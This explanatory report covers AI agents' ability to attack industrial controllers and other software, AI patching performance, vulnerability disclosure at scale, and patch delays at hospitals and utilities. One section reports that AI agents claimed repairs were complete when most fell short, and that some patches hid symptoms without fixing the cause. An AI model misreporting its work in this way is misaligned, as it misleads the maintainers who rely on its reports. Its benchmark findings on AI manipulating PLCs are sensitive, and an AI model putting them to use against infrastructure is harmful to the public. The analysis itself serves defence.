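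Early reports of attacks on industrial equipment are not always right. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to add a dangerous amount of lye to the city's water. The FBI later could not confirm an outside attack, and the former city manager said an employee had probably done it by accident.

### How well AI handles industrial equipment

AI companies and governments usually run their tests on office networks. AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", is an exception. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an office network, so the failure revealed little about its ability with industrial equipment.

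By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Like AISI's first office range, Cooling Tower had no defenders and let the model start inside the network. But later models have taken over much harder office networks, so by the end of the year the best of them could probably complete Cooling Tower more than three times in ten.

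In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 reproduce known kinds of attack on a realistic physical model of a water treatment plant, built so that defenders can practise. They wanted to see what the defences missed, fix them and try again. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of multiple weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another known way to do the same thing.

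The people who saved those weeks were experts who had built the tools Claude used. The experiment therefore shows that AI can make a capable team much faster, which helps defenders who want to test a plant repeatedly. It doesn't show that someone who couldn't have built the tools would have made any progress.

#### From access to a physical effect

The most informative test starts at the point where the Muleshoe attackers did not know what to do next. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents network access to real commercial PLCs controlling a simulated process, and asked them to push the process into a harmful state and keep it there. The researchers told the agents what kind of process it was, but not how to communicate with the controller or which of its values mattered.

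They tested five families of models on four controllers and four processes, for a total of 240 attempts.

| How far the agent got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| It never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| It obtained a reading but never changed a value that affected the process | 5 |
| It changed such a value but did not achieve a lasting effect | 62 |
| It kept the process in the harmful state | 75 |

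The agents succeeded 31% of the time, and at least one succeeded with every combination of controller and process. Attempts took about half an hour on average. Most failures came early, when an agent couldn't communicate properly with the controller. Once an agent had changed a value that mattered, it went on to succeed in 55% of attempts.

At that last stage, agents with a fuller view of the process succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. The comparison covers only attempts that reached that stage, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Still, it makes sense that an attacker who can see what the machinery is doing would find it easier to disrupt.

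These results weaken Lindsay's argument somewhat. He thought that getting from access to a physical effect was one of the hardest parts of an attack, and general-purpose agents with no prepared knowledge of the controller managed it in a sizeable minority of cases. But the simulated processes were simplified versions of real ones, and the agents did not have to break into a network first. A harmful state in a simulation also might not lead to a broken machine in a real plant, which may have mechanical safety devices that no controller can override and operators who notice when a pump sounds wrong.

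#### Existing exploits and attack plans

Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit for one model of PLC to work on another model from the same manufacturer. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the device disabled. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs that water utilities and other industries use.

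An amateur could afford the work, but security researchers directed it, had the hardware, and started with a working exploit. Disabling the device might be good enough for a vandal, but it is a failure for someone who wants to control a plant without being noticed.

In October, the industrial security company Frenos published the results of nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models. In 2,520 of these tests, a model received information about a target and had to produce a complete attack plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36%, and the best American open-weight model in 5%.

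Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or refused to help. The open-weight result, which matters most for people without access to restricted models, was well below the best. Frenos's chief technology officer said that better supporting software could have improved the scores. However, nobody carried out the plans, and the state teams behind Triton and the 2016 attack on Kyiv presumably had plans too. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells security testing to the companies they might frighten.

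Sabin adds that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack may disrupt it. Clumsy attackers are therefore more dangerous here than on an office network, where a failed attempt usually does nothing. An agent could also cause a shutdown that its user did not intend.

### The summer of 2026

In late July 2026, attackers targeted water systems across the United States. Officials in Minnesota counted more than 30 there alone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspected a link to hackers backed by Iran, which was then at war with the United States. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*).

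Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water or took their systems offline and ran them by hand. The attackers affected the water pressure in some towns. Most of these effects ranged from a nuisance to a short shutdown. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so 100 victims is about 0.2% of them, but few earlier attacks on industrial equipment had reached as many.

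Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, cites a report in *The Telegraph* of a more serious incident, in which Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant and shut it down for four days without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. As of late August, the type of plant and the equipment the hackers had reached were not publicly known. An expert at the industrial security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents.

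#### What the August advisory establishes

On 19 August, in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. Stuxnet attacked controllers from the same product family.

The agencies write that this is "not a theoretical risk". They say attackers are looking for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, and are using AI to write programs that exploit known weaknesses. The targets are mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring and practising so that they can disrupt these facilities later. In some cases, the attackers changed data in controllers as well as reading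 it.

This is good evidence that real attackers now use AI to develop tools for industrial equipment, but it isn't evidence of damage. The agencies name no victims and describe no shutdown, accident or broken machine. They list failures that could cause explosions, such as interference with safety systems, only as possibilities.

The agencies also do not connect the scripts to the attacks on water systems. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, notes that the warning seems to extend the campaign beyond water, and Sabin reports that the same type of device played a key role in the water attacks. A connection is therefore plausible, but no one has shown that AI helped attackers change the water pressure in an American town.

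The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, but they do not identify the attackers or say how skilled they were. The scripts could have come from beginners who could not have written them without AI, or from a state team that used AI to save time. If the attackers are Iranian, a state team is more likely, since Iranian groups have studied American infrastructure for years.

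Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also said that the second half of such an operation, causing the physical effect, takes little effort once the attackers have done the first half. There is some reason to doubt this. In the PLCBench tests, nearly half of the agents that reached the right controls still failed to cause a lasting effect, and the attackers in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia failed despite far more preparation. Proctor's claim is more plausible for attackers who would be satisfied with any disruption.

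### Which of Stuxnet's requirements AI removes

AI has changed some of the things that Stuxnet's makers needed much more than others.

| Requirement | Effect of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zero-days | Supplies many of them |
| Time | Shortens the technical work, but not the waiting |
| Process engineering | Reduces the knowledge an attacker needs |
| Intelligence on the plant | Helps with public information, less with the rest |
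| Test equipment | Leaves most of the need in place |
| A way into an isolated network | Leaves most of the obstacle in place |

AI comes closest to supplying zero-days. Mythos Preview and the Chinese students' agents each found more possible zero-days than the four Stuxnet used. But these were mostly in ordinary software and network equipment, and specialised industrial products may be harder for attackers to obtain and study. The attackers in the August advisory did not need zero-days because the controllers they targeted had known weaknesses that nobody had fixed.

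The time needed for technical work has fallen from weeks to hours in at least one laboratory. But much of Stuxnet's four or more years probably went on things that faster programming wouldn't have sped up, such as waiting for a contractor to visit the plant and for centrifuges to wear out slowly enough to look like ordinary failures. An attacker who only wants to cause damage wouldn't have to wait for either.

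AI could help people with little skill most with process engineering. An expert quoted by Sabin in August said that attackers might once have had to get a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. A model can already explain much of the manuals, and the PLCBench agents could find harmful settings by trying things and watching the result. Stuxnet's makers needed far more knowledge than this because they had to do damage while everything appeared normal. Trial and error is also riskier in a real plant, where a wrong guess may set off an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

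An attacker who wants a particular effect also needs **intelligence on the plant**. Manuals describe how a type of controller works, but not which pump it runs at a certain waterworks or what happens downstream when the pump stops. An intruder could steal documents containing some of this information, and AI helps with the theft and with sorting what has been stolen. Other details may be known only to the people who work there. PLCBench supplied a description of the process and a live view of its state, which an attacker would have had to find.

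AI helps less with the need for **test equipment**. It can write a simulation of a plant, but the simulation can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real plant. Anyone can buy ordinary controllers, and Forescout's researchers could afford to ruin theirs. A row of centrifuges or a power station's turbine is much harder to buy or replace. Attackers can experiment on the victim's equipment instead, but they risk giving themselves away, as the Triton team did when its mistake stopped the plant.

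AI does not connect an isolated network to the outside. It could help attackers deceive a contractor, which is how Stuxnet's makers got in, but a person or device still has to carry the software onto the network. Real isolation remains one of the best protections for a plant, though many operators wrongly believe they have it. As Proctor pointed out to Greig, an outside supplier may have connected a controller to the internet without the owner's knowledge.

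How much these changes add to the danger depends on the attacker's goal. Secretly wearing out a thousand centrifuges would still take a state's resources. Interrupting a small town's water takes no zero-day if the controller is exposed, and no test centrifuges or contractors. An attacker with that goal mainly lacks an understanding of the controls, which AI can partly provide. The SaferAI study assumes that amateurs can't attack critical infrastructure. For small utilities with exposed equipment, that assumption was already doubtful when hacktivists reached the controls in Muleshoe, and it is harder to defend now that an agent can sometimes work out what the controls do.

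## Whether AI repairs software as well as it attacks it

The attackers in the August advisory were looking for controllers with known weaknesses that nobody had fixed. An AI model that can find such weaknesses for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers, and it may be able to write the repairs. Defenders could then remove many vulnerabilities before newcomers could use them. In recent tests, however, AI was often better at attacking software than at repairing it. An even larger obstacle is that AI finds weaknesses faster than people can check and fix them.

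### What each side needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attacks and unpredictably shift the balance between the two.

A defender has to fix every flaw an attacker might find, while an attacker needs only one that works against the target. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, but no test can show a defender that a repair will stop an exploit nobody has thought of yet. Each repair also has to leave the rest of the software working.

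Defenders also have advantages. They can search new code for flaws before they release it. They have the source code, the human-readable version of a program, which makers of commercial software usually keep private, though attackers can read it too if the software is open source. And one repair protects every user who installs it, no matter how many people want to attack them, which becomes more valuable if AI widens the pool of attackers.

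But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects, which do much of their work in public, therefore have less time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

### When the flaws run out

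Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides get better at finding vulnerabilities. In their simplest model, a program contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the ones the defender has missed, so on average:

**usable vulnerabilities = A × (N − D) / N**

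Suppose the program has ten vulnerabilities and both sides search equally hard.

| Each side finds | The attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few vulnerabilities, they mostly find different ones, so more searching helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than five, the defender has found so many that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. If this is right, AI that improves both sides' searches could make software less safe at first and then much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where an army can cover the whole border only if it is large enough.

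In the model, the number of attackers matters only if the defender has missed some vulnerabilities. If the defender has found five of the ten, one attacker who finds a single vulnerability has 0.5 usable ones on average, while ten such attackers have about 3.3 different usable ones between them.

The model assumes no new vulnerabilities, but developers keep writing code, and new code usually contains some. If each update added three vulnerabilities, a defender who found three per update would never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems, and find them faster than developers introduce new ones.

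The model also assumes that what one side finds is independent of what the other finds. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a vulnerability that a defender has found, so defensive searches do little to stop them. His argument fits the model when both sides search very little. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find more of the same vulnerabilities, which would help defenders.

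There is some evidence of this overlap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had marked two of its AI's findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,650 in early November. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's findings were waiting. The sudden jump may also reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records.

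Defenders also have to search for flaws, because attackers gain if only they search more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result depends on whether companies invest in defence.

The model's most important simplification for the question of repair is that it treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender has found it. If the defender instead repairs only half of what it finds, and the attacker can still use the rest, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker, who ends up with five usable vulnerabilities when each side has found all ten. If the defender repairs 80%, the attacker's total peaks at about three and then falls to two. In this model, an equal increase in searching by both sides can help defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find.

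### Attack and repair on the same vulnerabilities

In the most direct comparison, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave AI agents the same vulnerabilities to attack and to repair. The largest group was 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack succeeded if it visibly triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could still be built and the flaw no longer showed the same signs.

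| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly better at attacking software than at repairing it. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at repair, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 15 percentage points.

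The two OpenAI models used the same supporting software, so their results are easier to compare. GPT-5.3-Codex failed at 48 attacks and 34 repairs, while GPT-5.5 failed at only 8 attacks but still failed at 31 repairs. If other models improve in the same way, progress in AI will help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The results also depended on the type of flaw. In 20 of the cases, the program kept using memory it had already released. Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 but repaired only 11.

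#### Vulnerabilities with no public answer

Training data may include exploits and fixes for well-known vulnerabilities, so Heldt and colleagues also tested seven AI systems in five software environments with no published solution. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, some of which they had reported privately but developers had not yet fixed. For the fifth, the researchers built their own variant of a communication protocol.

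The agents had up to three hours for each task. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Repairs also had to keep the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair. On a separate set of cryptography tasks, which involve methods for keeping data secret and detecting tampering, repair scores were higher in both environments, by 0.60 and 0.20.

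These gaps don't translate directly into a real-world advantage because the two roles have different standards for success. A patch that closes the hole but breaks a feature can score zero, while an attacker doesn't have to preserve anything. Attack's average lead of 0.16 across all five environments also hides the differences between them, and would be a misleading forecast for environment A. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues more generally that deciding which side the balance favours is not very useful, partly because people use "balance" to mean different things, such as the amount of damage or the difficulty of an attack.

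#### How open-weight models did

The results also varied by system:

| System | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best repair score and almost matched the best attack score. A volunteer maintainer without access to restricted models could therefore use one of the best repair tools in the study. Attackers could use it too, and it scored nearly twice as high on attack as on repair. Kimi K3, also open-weight, scored four times as high on attack as on repair.

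GPT-5.6 Sol's low attack score is surprising, given how well it did on AISI's first office network. OpenAI's safeguards might have lowered its score, although Daybreak Blue, which the researchers used through OpenAI's access programme for security work, scored no higher. The exact ranking is uncertain because each system's scores come from only nine or ten comparisons and the systems used different supporting software.

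The study measures what agents can do alone on selected tasks. It doesn't show how much they would help a beginner attack software or a maintainer repair it, because no people worked with them. The agents didn't have to break into a real organisation's network or get their patches installed on anyone's computer. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well and models that had done well in earlier security tests, so the scores aren't averages for all software or all AI models.

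### Repairs that only look right

A patch can stop one exploit and still leave the software open to another. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals during the defenders' work when the original exploit no longer worked and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of these intervals (18%), another exploit worked. Some intervals covered unfinished work and many came from the same session, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

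In a harder test, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch and try to get around it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of these rounds, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way past it. However, the attacker also won if the patch broke the software, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

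The agents also reported success too readily. Of the 12 repairs with known scores that agents said they had completed on the nonpublic tasks, nine fell short of full marks. A maintainer who trusted these reports would have released faulty patches. Telling agents where in the code to look raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments and left them unchanged in the other two.

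Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar problem with older agents. They had two agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patch vulnerabilities from a competition. Two people independently reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected 20 of one agent's 53 and 26 of the other's 57.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Others fixed the flaw in one place but not elsewhere, or introduced new bugs. One patch made part of the program unreachable. The automatic checks had included tests of whether the software still worked. Heldt and colleagues' checks on the 209 known vulnerabilities included no such tests, so some of the repairs counted as successful there would probably fail a human review too.

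### Planted flaws and real ones

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In its August 2025 final, seven teams entered AI systems that found and repaired vulnerabilities for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43.

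In the final, the systems patched 68% of the planted vulnerabilities, or 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. But the teams had large budgets. Each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for using language models.

Planted vulnerabilities may be easier to repair than real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that basic existing techniques could solve about half of the planted ones under ideal conditions. DARPA counted 18 real vulnerabilities and 11 patches. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, of which the systems patched 12. The AI of 2025 could repair roughly half of the real vulnerabilities it found, not accounting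 for patches that maintainers might reject.

### What became of Glasswing's discoveries

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has searched for real vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. The best results came from companies working on their own code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Outsiders can't measure most of the partners' work, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

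Figures for the open-source part of the project are public. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserves the May figures from Anthropic's dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
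| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched vulnerabilities tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. In the simple model, defenders who repaired only 12% of the vulnerabilities they found would never benefit if they and attackers both found more at the same pace. This may be too pessimistic, because maintainers may still patch many of the remaining vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent many of the reports recently, and it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

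Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, or 0.6%, which VulnCheck calls "a staggering failure". The comparison is misleading because the 37,966 findings include every suspected flaw, even those nobody has checked (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are only the fixes marked in the ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers published without replying to the bug report.

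The 12% figure may understate how many of the real vulnerabilities have been patched, because some of those reported may not be real. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also miss some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws in the May results had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic withheld them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That reason is sound at first but weakens as users install the patches, and Anthropic has promised to publish much more about the flaws at that point.

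### Why repairs are slow

According to Anthropic, serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

False alarms and exaggerated warnings take up some of maintainers' time. Security firms judged 94% of the Anthropic findings they checked to be valid. But Cornelißen points out that they had checked only about 17% of the findings, and that the valid ones include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. He also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

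The maintainers of curl had already found little of value in Mythos Preview's first reports. Of 34 reports that curl has published from a later Anthropic programme, VulnCheck says the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl receives so many reports from all sources that since late October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

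The later programme is a scanner that Anthropic opened to open-source projects on 8 October. It had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws. People had checked about 6,000 of them, and nearly 5,000 reports went unchecked to projects that had asked for them. Maintainers get unchecked reports sooner, but have to check them themselves.

KIberschutz, a much smaller programme run by Cornelißen, did better with fewer reports. It has used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and Cornelißen says the projects have fixed 80% of them. He credits the practice of checking every finding and including evidence that maintainers can reproduce. He is describing his own programme, and maintainers can deal with a few carefully chosen reports more easily than thousands. Still, the result suggests that better reports can raise the share that maintainers fix, even when AI does much of the searching.

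When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patched software to users. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes wider industry efforts to protect open-source software. At least for projects that already have more reports than they can handle, paying more people to review and fix code may now improve security more than another model that finds flaws faster.

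## Whether hospitals and utilities can use the defensive gains

Once a patch exists, whoever runs the software still has to install it. That often takes weeks or months, while attackers may start exploiting a newly published vulnerability within days.

### From a discovery to a protected machine

Whoever finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch and publishes it with a description of the problem. Each organisation that uses the software then has to work out which of its machines need the patch, test it, get approval, schedule downtime, and install it.

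AI is making the private stage harder to protect. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of finding one exploit before its patch was public.

The private stage can also be slow, especially for industrial equipment. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) describes several cases in which the company reported flaws that attackers were already exploiting, then waited more than 90 days for a public announcement while attacks continued elsewhere.

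Installing the patch is slow too. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, uses records from more than 13,000 organisations and CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, counting from when a scanner detected it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days, counting from disclosure. Neither figure separates testing, approval and waiting for downtime, so it is hard to say which causes most of the delay.

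Part of the problem is the number of flaws to patch. The median organisation had 16 of the catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Despite years of investment in faster patching, 60 to 70% of them were still open a week after detection, and Verizon suggests this may be close to the limit of what organisations can do with their current resources. AI is adding to the patching work. Poireault reports that Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026.

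### How soon attackers arrive

Google estimates that the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to below zero by 2024, meaning that exploitation began before the patch came out (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examines 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers third-quarter data from the security company Rapid7.

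| Interval | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to full repair | 2025 | Median of 43 days | Verizon |
| Disclosure to repair | Two years to February 2026 | Median of 87 days | Poireault |
| Publication to known exploitation | First half of 2026 | Median of 80 days | Garrity |
| Disclosure to exploitation | Third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week | Pogorelec |
| Patch to exploitation | 2025 | Average of minus 7 days | Help Net Security |

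The three figures for attackers look contradictory, partly because a few very early attacks can pull an average down sharply. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 30 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 340 days before it. On average, exploitation then starts seven days before the patch, although anyone who patched within four weeks would have beaten the attackers on nine of the ten flaws. Garrity's median is much longer partly because it includes old flaws that nobody had seen attackers use until this year.

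Rapid7's figure is the most worrying for slow organisations. If it applied to the flaws in Verizon's data, and organisations patched them no faster than other flaws, attackers would start exploiting the flaw before it was patched in at least four cases out of ten. Most of the unpatched machines might still escape, because attackers can exploit a flaw somewhere in the world without attacking a particular hospital.

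One campaign shows how little time defenders can have. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws, disclosed four days earlier, in a print-management program. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. Half were schools, though this may only reflect who uses the program. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so restrictions on the leading models would not have prevented the campaign.

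In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. That would have been just fast enough for the print-management program, if its patches came out with the disclosure. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA only encourages other organisations to do the same. CISA says the order also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether anyone broke in before the patch was applied.

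Slow organisations can still benefit from patching, because attackers keep using old flaws. Verizon's researchers looked at 991 catalogued vulnerabilities with recent signs of exploitation. Attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80% of that group dated from before 2024. A hospital that can't patch anything within a week could still fix these older flaws. It also doesn't need to fix everything, since VulnCheck added only about 14 exploited vulnerabilities to its list for every 1,000 published in the first half of 2026.

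### Why hospitals and utilities are slow

The medians cover many industries, and hospitals and utilities have reasons to be slower than most. Some of their equipment is so old that its maker no longer supports it. A pump controller can work for decades, and a utility that needs money for pipes may think it wasteful to replace one because of its software. Even newer equipment may have flaws with no fix. According to Dragos, 25% of the security advisories about industrial products in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk.

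Hospitals have a similar problem with medical devices. They usually can't alter the software in an infusion pump or a scanner, because the manufacturer has to confirm that the device remains safe. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't need to review a change made only to improve security, but the manufacturer's checks still take time. The hospital then has to take the device out of use to update it.

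Power plants and waterworks can often reasonably wait until the next planned shutdown to patch a flaw, since interrupting the process can do more damage than the flaw. Dragos judged that only 3% of the industrial vulnerabilities it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for maintenance or be handled by other protections, and 27% were not worth fixing.

These judgements may be out of date, however, because they partly depend on how much effort attackers will make. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues that AI makes it worthwhile to develop an attack that is useful against only one target. If he is right, rare equipment loses some of the protection it got from being unfamiliar.

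Money and staff are harder to measure. OPSWAT and SANS Institute (2025) reported that industrial security budgets were not keeping up with attacks, but OPSWAT sells security products and would benefit from larger budgets.

In October 2024, the EPA Office of Inspector General ran an external check of 1,062 American water systems that each served at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people, and less serious weaknesses at another 211.

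Those were the large systems. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) says that security assessments and emergency plans are required of utilities with more than 3,300 customers but voluntary for smaller ones. Roughly four in five community water systems fall below that threshold. The requirement hasn't ensured that larger systems comply. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of the law.

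### Where AI has helped defenders

Two British government projects provide some of the best evidence of what AI can do for defenders outside a test range. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the first, in which staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

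The models found several critical flaws. The most interesting was a mistake in how the platform separated its users, which let one researcher reach other people's data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project spent less than £1,000 on AI.

Staff time was the larger expense. Asking a model to read the source code looked like the easiest method, but it took the most human time. It produced the most warnings of serious flaws, and experienced engineers had to go through them and reject those that were exaggerated or that described deliberate choices.

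The second project covered nine government organisations. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams searched the government's public source code for a month and reported 407 findings. The AI use cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. The teams already knew about some of the weaknesses. They fixed every critical weakness and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

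Participants concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how they organised the work, and AISI thinks any recent model would probably help. Hospitals that can't get the restricted models may therefore still benefit. But both projects depended on specialists who could check the results, and many small hospitals have none.

Hospitals also buy most of their software, so they usually can't read or fix its source code. But they control their own passwords, permissions and network connections. AISI's project is therefore the more useful model for them, since its best discovery was a configuration error.

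There is less evidence on monitoring and incident response. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists uses that AISI and the NCSC have proposed for AI, such as sorting alerts, summarising records for analysts and cutting off suspicious users automatically. The article gives no results for any of them.

When AISI tested whether its own monitoring detected the attacking agents, a basic commercial alert system flagged nothing. A more advanced system flagged some of the behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to obtain other accounts' permissions. An organisation with good monitoring and someone to read the alerts can therefore detect such agents. Industrial sites often lack good monitoring. Dragos found it adequate in only 46% of the networks it assessed.

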